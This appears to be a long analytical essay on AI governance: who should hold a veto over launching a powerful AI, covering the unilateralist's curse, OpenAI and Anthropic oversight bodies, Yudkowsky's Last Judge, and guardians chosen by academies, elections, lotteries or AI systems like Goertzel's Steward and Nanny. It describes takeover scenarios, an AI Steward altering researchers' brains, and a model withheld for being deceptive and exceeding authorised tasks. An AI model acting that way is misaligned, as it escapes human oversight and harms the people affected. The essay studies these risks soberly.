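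A self-improving AI would be more consequential than any cipher, so Davida's quick victory may not reassure an AI lab. Nuclear weapons would have been a better example for Hibbard. In the same hearings, a lawyer for the Department of Energy read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as allowing no private property in weapon designs. A government that thought of AI this way could do much more than silence the inventor, and the builders would keep their discretion only until officials understood what the lab had.

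Hibbard eventually asked Yudkowsky how he expected to get around this, in an email of 10 May titled *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its safe design except through government action. The copy Hibbard put online includes no reply.

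Yudkowsky's earlier writing partly answers Hibbard's question. In 2001 he wanted to win other projects over by argument and informal pressure, a possibility the question leaves out, though this would have to work on every project capable of launching. The AI in his Sysop Scenario, by contrast, would sweep the Earth with tiny robots before it offered anybody a choice, leaving governments no time to react. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would be serving everyone and the Institute wouldn't be ruling anybody. That is a real difference, but a government that found out beforehand might act before it could see that difference in practice.

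### Ten careful labs

Suppose ten labs, all run by conscientious people who want the best for everyone, have each built an AI. Launching any of them would be a disaster. Each lab studies the question and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to launch. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them launches.

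*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. The person who acts tends to be the one who has most underestimated the harm. In the example, the risk is 5 percent with one lab, 64 percent with twenty, and over 99 percent with a hundred. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in 2001. He guessed that once computing power was abundant enough to reward cheating on safety, humanity might get through with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

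Real labs don't make independent mistakes. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and run similar tests, so if one misses a danger the others may well miss it too. If they always erred together, the risk would be 5 percent however many labs there were. But a lab that improves its AI step by step has to make the decision repeatedly. Ten labs that each face four independent decisions have an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong launch among them.

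The obvious remedy is for the labs to agree not to act alone. If at least six of the ten had to approve, the chance of a wrong launch would fall below three in a million, although the real figure would be far higher because the labs would share some mistakes. Requiring all ten to approve would be safer still, but it could also block a good launch. If each lab had a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, this would happen 40 percent of the time.

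*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record favors people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to making conformity a general rule for life, but it is less convincing about a launch. Most of the mavericks in the history books could have been wrong without wiping out humanity, and the books could not include one who did, because nobody would be left to write them.

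### Boards, foundations and trusts

A company can also try to restrain itself by setting up a body to oversee it. From early on, OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to its mission instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

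The dispute is only indirect evidence about how a decision to launch an AI would go, because it wasn't about a launch. But the board lost despite its clear legal right to act, because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. Hibbard had expected employers to overrule their researchers, whereas here the employees overruled the board to bring back the chief executive.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 under terms it settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee could block the release of a model even if the company's own risk rules allowed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in September 2023, has no veto over any model. Instead, it holds a special class of stock that lets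 its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority.

| Guardian | Who chooses its members | What it can block | Who can replace or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | The board itself | Anything, by replacing the company's directors | The board itself, or a court applying charity law |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The release of a model | The foundation's board |
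| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Nothing directly, but it can elect most of the directors | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |

OpenAI's committee has the more useful power on paper, since it can reject a particular model, but it lacks independence. When the new structure began, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, the professor who chaired the safety committee. If the committee blocked something important, most of the people who could replace its members would also be directors of the company it had blocked.

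Anthropic's trustees are further from the business, but they could not stop a launch quickly. They would first have to learn of it, and then the directors they had elected would have to overrule or dismiss the managers. If the trustees became an obstacle, enough stockholders could vote to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This power is useful because otherwise nobody could correct a trust that had gone wrong, but it leaves the final decision to the people with the most money at stake.

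A power to block releases also takes effect late. The kind of launch that worried the early writers could happen inside the lab, when staff use a new model to help build the next one. Piper points out that the pace picks up each time a lab approves a model for its own use. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. By the time a guardian reviews a model for public release, that model might already have helped to build its successor.

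None of these arrangements gives outsiders a vote. Piper is convinced that the public doesn't know of the plan to automate AI research and would try to stop it if it knew. She may be wrong about how people would react, but the company guardians have no way of finding out.

### Restraint, alone and together

Labs do sometimes hold back models. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

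This is good evidence for letting the builders decide. The people closest to the model found a fault that an outside board might have missed, and the company gave up a planned release because of it. It is also a fairly easy case. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was a matter of weeks. We don't know what it would have done if fixing the problem had needed two years and a rival had been six months behind. Dropping a release also doesn't by itself prevent a lab from using the model in its own research.

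A lab that expects to lose its lead by waiting has less reason to wait unless the others wait too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The shared perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed in November would be a form of joint restraint. Such an agreement could replace the ten labs' separate decisions with one.

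An agreement among the builders to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

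The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. A private deal to delay new models would be much riskier for them. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. AI companies could argue that a pause in development is different from a ban on price competition, but they would be arguing this after making the deal, with a great deal of money at stake.

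The subscribers have reason to worry. Four companies that agreed to release new models less often could save on research, keep charging for the old ones, and claim they were being cautious. A broad antitrust exemption would protect that agreement as well as sincere ones. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on what to do. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which safety talks between labs are lawful. If the labs want to bind one another to a delay, their safest course is to ask for a law that imposes it on all of them, though lawmakers would then make the decision instead of the builders.

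## A veto without the power to steer

Lawmakers who take the decision away from the builders could give a guardian the power to refuse a launch but no say in what the AI will do. Yudkowsky described such a guardian in 2004, as a check on himself and his programmers.

### What the Last Judge would see

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would answer much harder questions of this kind for everyone alive, by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these predicted wishes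 agree.

A strong, settled wish among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent, so agreement here doesn't mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, though he decided within days that this rule might not belong in the first version. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to shut itself down safely.

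Before launching such an AI, the programmers might want to look at the future it predicts. The Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, would look at it on their behalf and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't certain that the plan needed a judge. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI would determine which checks were necessary, and that a judge would be hard to set up safely.

### Why only an off switch

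Yudkowsky's rule for the programmers was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". If they adjust the AI until it produces a future they like, they have substituted their wishes for humanity's, which he counted as taking over the world. Declining to launch it imposes nothing on anyone. He argued that they have no obligation to build something they want no part of, and that until the last moment they can say no and leave humanity "no worse off than before".

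Yudkowsky applied the rule strictly. When a questioner worried that the predicted majority might take away a minority's rights, he agreed that this could happen but still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The most he would allow was a judge who could turn the whole thing off.

The rule depends on the moral distinction between doing something to people and declining to do something for them. A taxi driver who refuses to take you to the airport, for example, is different from one who drives you somewhere against your will. But people who can refuse often get their way by letting others know what they would accept. Suppose the programmers know that a judge will reject any AI that gives her country less than 30 percent of the wealth it creates. They don't want to waste ten years of work, so they build one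 that gives her country 30 percent, and she approves it without ever having touched the design. Such influence is welcome if the judge is known to insist only that the AI not kill anyone, but it becomes steering when she wants something that most other people don't.

### Three attempts or sixteen

After a refusal, the team could try a different way of working out what people want. Yudkowsky mentions extrapolating from an idealised generic person, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Each refusal then replaces one future with another, so a judge who keeps refusing is in effect choosing among them.

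Information theory gives a way to measure the choice. Picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single it out. Yudkowsky would allow at least three tries, and log₂ 3 is about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries give four bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and he thought a team should be extremely reluctant to go that far. He called it gerrymandering to flip through acceptable solutions looking for one that suits you especially well. (His 1.6 bits cover only which of the three designs runs. A judge who may also reject all three has four possible outcomes, or two bits.)

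The judge can quickly steer the outcome by refusing designs, without editing any code. Suppose each design favours her country by a random score between 0 and 100, and she secretly cares only about that score. If she has to take the first design, she gets 50 on average. If she can pick the best of three, she gets 75, and with sixteen she gets about 94.

But bits measure how finely a judge can choose, not how much depends on the choice. Deciding whether everyone dies takes only one bit, fewer than the four needed to pick one of sixteen wallpapers. A single veto can therefore be an enormous power, even though it is a poor tool for getting one particular future.

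Allowing many attempts is dangerous even if the judge is perfectly fair. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online article last updated in 2023, where he warns that if a team needed a dozen tries, the design that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose nine designs in ten have a fatal flaw, and the judge approves every sound design but also approves one flawed design in ten. With one attempt, the chance of launching a flawed AI is 9 percent. With up to three attempts it is 22 percent, and with up to sixteen it is 46 percent. The chance of launching a sound one also rises, from 10 percent with one attempt to 51 percent with up to sixteen, so an eager team could easily persuade itself to keep trying.

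Yudkowsky would accept retrying the calculation with a few definitions of what humanity "wants", provided the search looked only for one under which people's wishes agree and stopped at the first that was good enough. He objected to a search guided by whether the searcher likes the answer. In practice the two kinds of search may be hard to tell apart, because someone who dislikes an answer can usually find a reason to call the calculation faulty.

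### A future that horrifies the judge

A judge who looks far enough ahead will probably hate some of what she sees. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. He thinks the abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage and perhaps wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considered it guaranteed that life after the Singularity would horrify us in some way, because things would get better. In the Arbital article, he imagines ancient Greeks appalled by a future without glorious deaths in combat.

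If he is right, the judge's horror is very weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and that she would be horrified by 90 percent of the good ones and 99 percent of the bad ones. Her horror then raises the chance that the future is bad from 50 percent to only 52. She needs more specific grounds for refusing, such as everyone being dead.

However, the comparison with 1800 is a little unfair to people of the past. Americans in 1800 would have disagreed about the America of 2000, and those who were enslaved would presumably have approved of it readily. The comparison also relies on changes that most readers now think were good. Someone from 1800 would have been right to be horrified by the battlefields of 1916.

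Refusing to look is also dangerous, because if the Greeks have made a programming error, their world gets turned into paperclips. Under Yudkowsky's compromise, one volunteer judge looks and answers 1 to approve or 0 to veto, and after a 0 the programmers learn nothing else. He suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would stop the judge from explaining a veto, but it would also give her a strong reason to approve, since a veto would kill her.

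A bare 0 also leaves the programmers with no idea what to fix. If the judge tells them, she begins to steer. Choosing one of eight standard reasons adds three bits to a refusal, and a long written opinion could describe the design she would have preferred. Regulators can't be as silent as the Last Judge, because they usually have to give reasons, partly so that courts and the public can check that they aren't acting on a whim.

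One person probably couldn't understand what she was looking at. The AI would predict a spread of possible futures for billions of people, and Yudkowsky allowed that our wishes, extrapolated far enough, might be incomprehensible to us. In one of his examples, a future has let infants follow their own predicted wishes and grow into something other than human adults. The judge has to weigh their weeping parents against sage arguments in moral philosophy, and Yudkowsky didn't expect to get all of ten such questions right himself. Somebody, or the AI itself, would also have to choose which parts of the future to show her, and could steer her decision that way, because a selection of true facts can make the same world look wonderful or monstrous.

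### Refusing while a rival waits

Yudkowsky's claim that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper, which implies that a refusal could lead to human extinction. He thought careless researchers would eventually destroy the world if nobody launched a safe AI first. He even wrote that after three failed tries it might be better to continue "despite cries of gerrymandering" than to let humanity perish.

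Hibbard raised this problem in 2005, asking how an AI that declines to go ahead because people's wishes don't agree would prevent anyone else from creating a superintelligence by another method. He thought such a failure was likely. He also read Yudkowsky as advising people to ignore politics, which would leave them no way to stop the others, and concluded that CEV would have no real impact on the future.

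The team in the earlier example could cut its AI's risk of killing everyone from 20 percent to 5 percent by testing for five more years. Suppose a rival has an AI with a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, and only the first launch affects the outcome. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival launches during those five years, waiting carries a total risk of 10.5 percent, so the judge should refuse to let the team launch now. If that chance is 50 percent, waiting carries a risk of 32.5 percent, so refusing is more dangerous than allowing the launch. The two options are equally risky when the chance is about 27 percent.

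A judge in this position needs to know what the rival will do, and her main source is likely to be the team that wants her approval. That team has a strong incentive to tell her that the rival is close. She can ignore this claim only if her refusal, or somebody else's, also binds the rival.

### A veto for the donors

Programmers who appoint their own judge could pick someone whose answer they already know. Yudkowsky later considered giving a veto to a different group. In a December open thread on the forum LessWrong (2010), a reader said it was scary that he wanted to run CEV on all of humanity, and that they saw no good reason to expect to survive the result. Yudkowsky replied that, besides the Last Judge, he had been "looking favorably" on a yes-or-no veto for the Singularity Institute's donors. The AI would predict what the donors would want on reflection, rather than poll them, and would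 give more weight to those who had donated a larger share of their income or made more effort by some other measure.

This weighting favours people who give a larger share of their income over people who give more money. A teacher who earns $40,000 and gives $4,000 would count four times as much as an investor who earns $10 million and gives $250,000. The Institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, so weighting by the sum given might have given the veto to a few rich people. One reader of the thread wondered whether donors would lower their incomes to raise their percentages. Someone joked that donors would get "the inside track on the singularity", and was told that donors would only be able to say no, and only once.

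That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why donors should have a veto when nobody else does. The amendment would let a small, self-selected group cancel what the rest of humanity would want. Yudkowsky later defended it by arguing that "Our own power may not be used against us", so fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. This is a good reason to let them stop working on an AI, but a weaker reason to let them switch off a finished one that billions of other people may need.

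The Arbital article replaces the donors with "contributors" and sets out a procedure. The AI predicts what everyone would want, then holds an up-or-down vote on the result, based on the contributors' predicted wishes. If the vote fails, the AI calculates again, leaving out those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. A second vote is held in the same way, and if that fails too, the AI shuts down. With three possible outcomes, the contributors again have about 1.6 bits.

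Yudkowsky noticed in 2010 that the process might "sneak just over the veto barrier" by producing a future barely good enough to pass. His remedy in the later article is to have the AI predict everyone's wishes as though no check existed. The contributors likewise have to vote as though there were no fallback, on whether the future is too horrible to allow, not on whether they could get a better one. An AI might manage this by deleting the relevant concerns from the minds it is predicting, but nobody can delete them from the mind of a real developer, who will know that a veto is coming.

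### A working switch and a bad aim

Adding a judge may also make people careless about the aim they ask it to approve. Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, argues that an off switch doesn't make it less urgent to work out what aim an AI should have. He mostly considers a switch held by a predicted, better-informed version of a person. The switch could malfunction, or reckless people who were sure of their aim could remove it. Even sensible people might disable it if it kept blocking their launch, they decided it was probably broken, and a rival was about to launch an AI with a terrible aim.

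A switch that works perfectly may not help either, because the judge may share the designers' mistake. Cederborg imagines a man called Steve, who joined the project only because he didn't understand what was wrong with its aim, and so doesn't object at the end. A wiser Steve might object, but the designers have to define "wiser", and their definition may rest on the same false assumption as the aim.

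Cederborg compares the switch to a seatbelt, which is dangerous to a driver who believes it makes crashes harmless, and to brakes, which can help a driver safely reach a place much worse than a crash. Similarly, a judge who weeds out malfunctioning AIs could help a team succeed at something dreadful. Cederborg doesn't oppose Last Judges, and thinks sane designers may well be better off with a switch.

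The history of CEV gives some support to his concern about aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested combining people's wishes by having representatives bargain, with each having a chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 99 percent of people would, as dictators, create a future worth +1 to everyone else, while the other 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. Failed talks are then worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The majority would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the scheme. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

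A Last Judge would probably have noticed a hellish outcome, but she could only send the team back to find a better aim. The delay would help only if somebody was working on finding one. Cederborg and Chi wrote in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024) that no research project was dedicated to this.

### An institution that can only say no

No lab in 2026 can show an oversight body a prediction of humanity's future, so the body's members would have to judge from test results, the lab's safety arguments and the behaviour of earlier models. They could still follow some of the Last Judge's rules. The AI couldn't start without the body's approval, so a delay or deadlock would count as a refusal. The body also couldn't amend the design, which would prevent its members from using the lab to build the AI they would like. Developers will try to anticipate the veto, so the law should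 specify the permitted grounds for refusal in advance and limit them to dangers. Developers' efforts to avoid a veto would then mostly make their AI safer.

The limit on attempts should apply to the developer, because a law that gave the body only three refusals would let a developer submit three hopeless designs and launch the fourth. After the third refusal, the project would have to stop until the developer had changed its approach. Yudkowsky was stricter, and told teams to rethink their whole strategy after one failure.

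An institution can't copy the judge's single decision if takeoff is gradual, because it has to approve one successor model after another. Four yes-or-no answers can carry four bits of information, as much as a choice among sixteen designs. Hibbard might have welcomed this, since he wanted a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity instead of a set of wishes computed once in advance. In the 2010 thread, a commenter answered a similar request for feedback by saying that nobody should let a human near the steering wheel of a car going 250 miles an hour. That is a good argument in a hard takeoff. In a slow one, people have time to see where they are going, and a body that approves every model will influence the direction even if it has no legal power to steer. Its members' preferences therefore matter more than those of a judge who answers once.

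## How guardians could be chosen, and removed

The preferences of an oversight body's members depend a good deal on how they are chosen. Members could appoint themselves, or academies, governments, voters or a lottery could choose them. Goertzel also considered giving the job to an AI. People have tried nearly all of these methods on other problems, and the results are a fair guide to how each might go wrong here.

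### People who appoint themselves

The simplest method is for the people who first see the danger to take charge and recruit others they trust. In an essay on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) calls the attitude behind this "Friendly AI vanguardism". Its adherents think a safe superintelligence is so hard to build that only a small, exceptionally rational group with the right goals should try. The OpenAI Foundation's board is a current example of self-selection because it fills its own vacancies, though its members needn't share that belief.

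A self-appointed group can be very able and independent of politicians. But its members tend to recruit people who agree with them, so they may all miss the same danger. Outsiders also can't easily tell a brilliant group from a deluded one, since both will describe themselves the same way. And if several such groups form, there is no set way to decide which is in charge.

Goertzel makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's idea of an international project whose scientists might work in physical isolation. Bostrom wrote that all of humanity could sponsor such a project through the United Nations, and that it might still employ only one scientist. The UN would have hired that scientist and could dismiss her, so she wouldn't be self-appointed. The problem is instead that her isolation would make it hard for anyone to know when she deserved dismissal.

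### Academies and governments

Hibbard wanted scientists to do the technical review. Under rules he drafted in May 2003, the National Academies of Engineering and Science, honorary societies that advise the American government, would oversee the inspection and review of every design for a powerful learning machine. In a looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince those inspectors that their work complied.

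He didn't say how the academies should pick the reviewers, but they already have a procedure for choosing their advisory committees. Federal law requires them to publish the names and short biographies of the people they appoint so that the public can comment. They must also exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it.

This method is good at finding competent people and gives them some distance from politicians, but it is poor at representation because scientists pick other scientists. In AI, many of the best-qualified reviewers will have worked for the labs or hope to. Academies also need money. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the National Academies had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, who owned the maker of the opioid OxyContin, while advising the government on opioids.

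Elected governments could appoint the guardians instead, which would give voters an indirect say. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to one party, and their five-year terms end in different years, so a new president inherits most of the commission from the last one. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A president who wanted an AI launched might also dismiss a guardian who refused to approve it.

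A national commission also represents only one nation. The UN General Assembly appoints a scientific panel on AI with forty members from around the world, but the panel can only assess evidence and report. Governments have been much more willing to share the choice of advisers than the choice of people who could stop them.

### Elections and referendums

Voters could choose the guardians directly. Arizona elects the five members of its Corporation Commission, which sets electricity prices, and the governor can't simply replace a member over a disagreement. But campaigns cost money, and the companies the winners will regulate have the most reason to provide it. In 2019 the parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility admitted spending $10.7 million on the 2014 elections, much of it through groups that didn't disclose their donors, and a leading AI company could afford to spend many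 times that amount.

Voters could also decide on the launch themselves. The nearest precedent is Austria's referendum in November 1978 on whether to start up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5 percent, by fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant has never operated. So voters can veto an expensive project at the last moment, and a government can obey them. However, the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted on him instead of the reactor. A referendum also suits a single launch much better than a series of them, because few electorates would study a new AI model every four months.

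Consulting people is easier than asking them to decide. In May 2026, California opened an online programme, Engaged California, to all its residents and asked them about AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular ideas were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box". Participants selected themselves, so they may have cared much more about AI than other residents did.

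### Selection by lot

Citizens' assemblies use a lottery to try to avoid this problem. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers post invitations to many people chosen at random and then draw the members from those who volunteer. The second draw can correct for age or sex, but not for every difference between people who volunteer and people who don't. If 10,000 people get letters and 300 volunteer, the organisers can balance their selection from the 300, but they still know very little about the other 9,700.

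A few small assemblies have considered AI. In November 2023, while governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, eleven people from England formed the People's Panel on AI. The organisers chose them by lottery and balanced the group to resemble the population. Over several days the members attended events around the summit, questioned experts and wrote seven recommendations. One was for a global governing body for AI that would include citizens and impartial experts as well as governments. Connected by Data, the group behind the panel, now hosts a campaign, the *Citizens' Track on AI*, to bring such assemblies into international AI governance.

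Eleven people can't represent a country very well. A view that 5 percent of the population holds has a 57 percent chance of being absent from a random group of eleven. In a group of 150, the chance is about one in 2,000. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes panels of this kind to oversee advanced AI, cites a French climate assembly of that size. Its members met for seven long weekends and wrote 149 proposals. By the essay's count, more than 60 percent of these are now policy, but in 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

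The best argument for a lottery is that it gives members better incentives. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs an organisation that promotes such assemblies, pointed out on the podcast Denizen that members have no re-election to think about and no campaigns that need financing. A lab would also find it hard to buy influence over people whose names it didn't know until the lottery had drawn them. But it could still influence what they hear. Most members would arrive knowing little about AI, so their decisions would depend heavily on who picks the witnesses and writes the briefing papers.

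Governments can also ignore the result. Organisers often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75 percent of members support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), and even these aren't always binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's report and presents it to the government. Some governments have to give reasons when they reject a recommendation, which is useful, but an assembly would need more power than that to act as a guardian.

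*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also claims that panels can reconvene fast enough to match the pace of technology. The European Union's latest panel doesn't support this. Its roughly 150 citizens took three months to produce their recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). If a lab finished a new model every four months, a panel that took three months to review each one would have one month off between models. A permanent jury could work faster, but its members would have to give up their jobs and would soon stop being ordinary citizens.

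Assemblies could instead make the decisions that don't have to be made quickly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that one assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and that another could judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. This seems a better use of assemblies than voting on individual launches. For example, an assembly doesn't need to read a particular model's test results to decide how much risk people should have to bear.

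*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a more ambitious assembly, one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the labs and governments to hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together, but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. The hunters need a way to check on one another and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang think evaluators who are brought in by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds won't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

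If such an assembly drew 100 members in proportion to population, about seventeen would be Chinese and four American. The American and Chinese governments would each have to trust a body they didn't control, though they might prefer that to trusting each other. The organisers would also need to reach people in China without letting officials choose who replied. The comparison with the stag hunt holds only if every lab prefers moving slowly together to winning, and a lab that is sure it can launch safely may prefer to win.

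Landemore has also suggested asking the public through the companies' own chatbots. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes her as saying that ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June, which is more people than any lottery could reach. But the companies that wanted to launch would be asking the questions, and people who avoid chatbots would have no say.

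### The Steward and the Nanny

All these guardians are people, with human speed and human temptations. In 2004 Goertzel suggested that an AI might do better. He thought technology might eventually make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. Safeguards could prevent this only if somebody watched everyone, and he suspected that this would take an AI brain.

Goertzel called his proposed AI guardian the Singularity Steward. It would be slightly more intelligent than people, and its goal would be to keep both itself and human life roughly as they are. It would make itself more intelligent only if an outside threat, such as an alien invasion, required it. Goertzel thought this would be much easier to build than an AI that has to stay benevolent while rewriting itself. The Steward would search surveillance data for people who might be developing dangerous technologies,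 and might one day scan brains worldwide for thoughts about self-modifying AI.

The Steward would also control the launch. It would study the Singularity slowly and cautiously with some selected scientists, and its hard-wired code would allow a move toward the Singularity only if both the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. Goertzel didn't say how large that majority had to be or who would count it.

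He had serious doubts about the plan. He thought that if anyone built a Steward, the builder would probably be "some particular power bloc" pursuing its own interests. He also thought the Steward might feel compelled to act "in a fascistic way", for instance by altering the brains of AI researchers who were determined to launch the Singularity according to their own theories. The idea grated on him, but he thought it might be the best option if the alternative was a badly planned Singularity. Altering brains would also make the public's veto worthless, because a guardian that can change people's minds this way can always obtain a vast majority.

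Goertzel saw two ways to get a good Steward. The first was that a relatively small group with good intentions could build it, perhaps an international team of scientists or a group inside the UN. This would be self-appointment again unless somebody else picked the group. The second was that the world's politics could become more rational and ethical before the Steward was built. He hoped that a "Global Brain", an AI that combined the thoughts of everyone on Earth, might help create the good institutions that people had failed to create by themselves. But the second route supposes that good institutions come before the AI.

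Seven years later, Goertzel (2011) returned to the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, which describes an AI as far above people as people are above apes, with control of a huge number of robots and access to worldwide surveillance. It would help end disease and scarcity, prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary. The purpose was to give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

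The Nanny would need less consent than the Steward. It wouldn't need anyone's agreement, but it would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If 20 percent of people favoured a step, 50 percent opposed it and the rest had no opinion, the Steward would have to wait, but the Nanny could probably go ahead. The Nanny's duty to hand over power could conflict with this inhibition, since after 200 years most people might dread the more intelligent successor. Goertzel suggested starting the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody had solved the hard problems by then.

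According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that anyone who could program a safe Nanny would already have solved most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that keeps its goals through radical self-improvement. He is probably right, but this answers only part of the objection, because the Nanny would still have to understand its goals correctly from the start, including what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. Goertzel conceded that there was no perfect way to specify those goals. He answered only "Oops" when he imagined someone asking what would happen if a fatal flaw became obvious just after the Nanny took over.

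Goertzel expected that either one party would install the AI Nanny without permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did. The Nanny's builders might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, since others who suspected a secret password might torture them for it. This reply is weak, because they could be tortured on suspicion even if no password existed. His suggestion that an open, international and democratic process should develop the Nanny is much better, but people would then have to choose guardians for the project before they had an AI guardian.

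No government has given an AI anything like this much power. Albania made an AI system called Diella its minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the prime minister who gave it the title can take it away.

### Who chooses the choosers?

Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel quotes in his 2015 essay, asked of letting a chosen few control advanced AI, "who will control these few?" He expected that people with guns and money would. Any more hopeful answer leads to an endless regress. If a committee appoints the guardians, somebody has to appoint the committee, and somebody else has to choose who does that.

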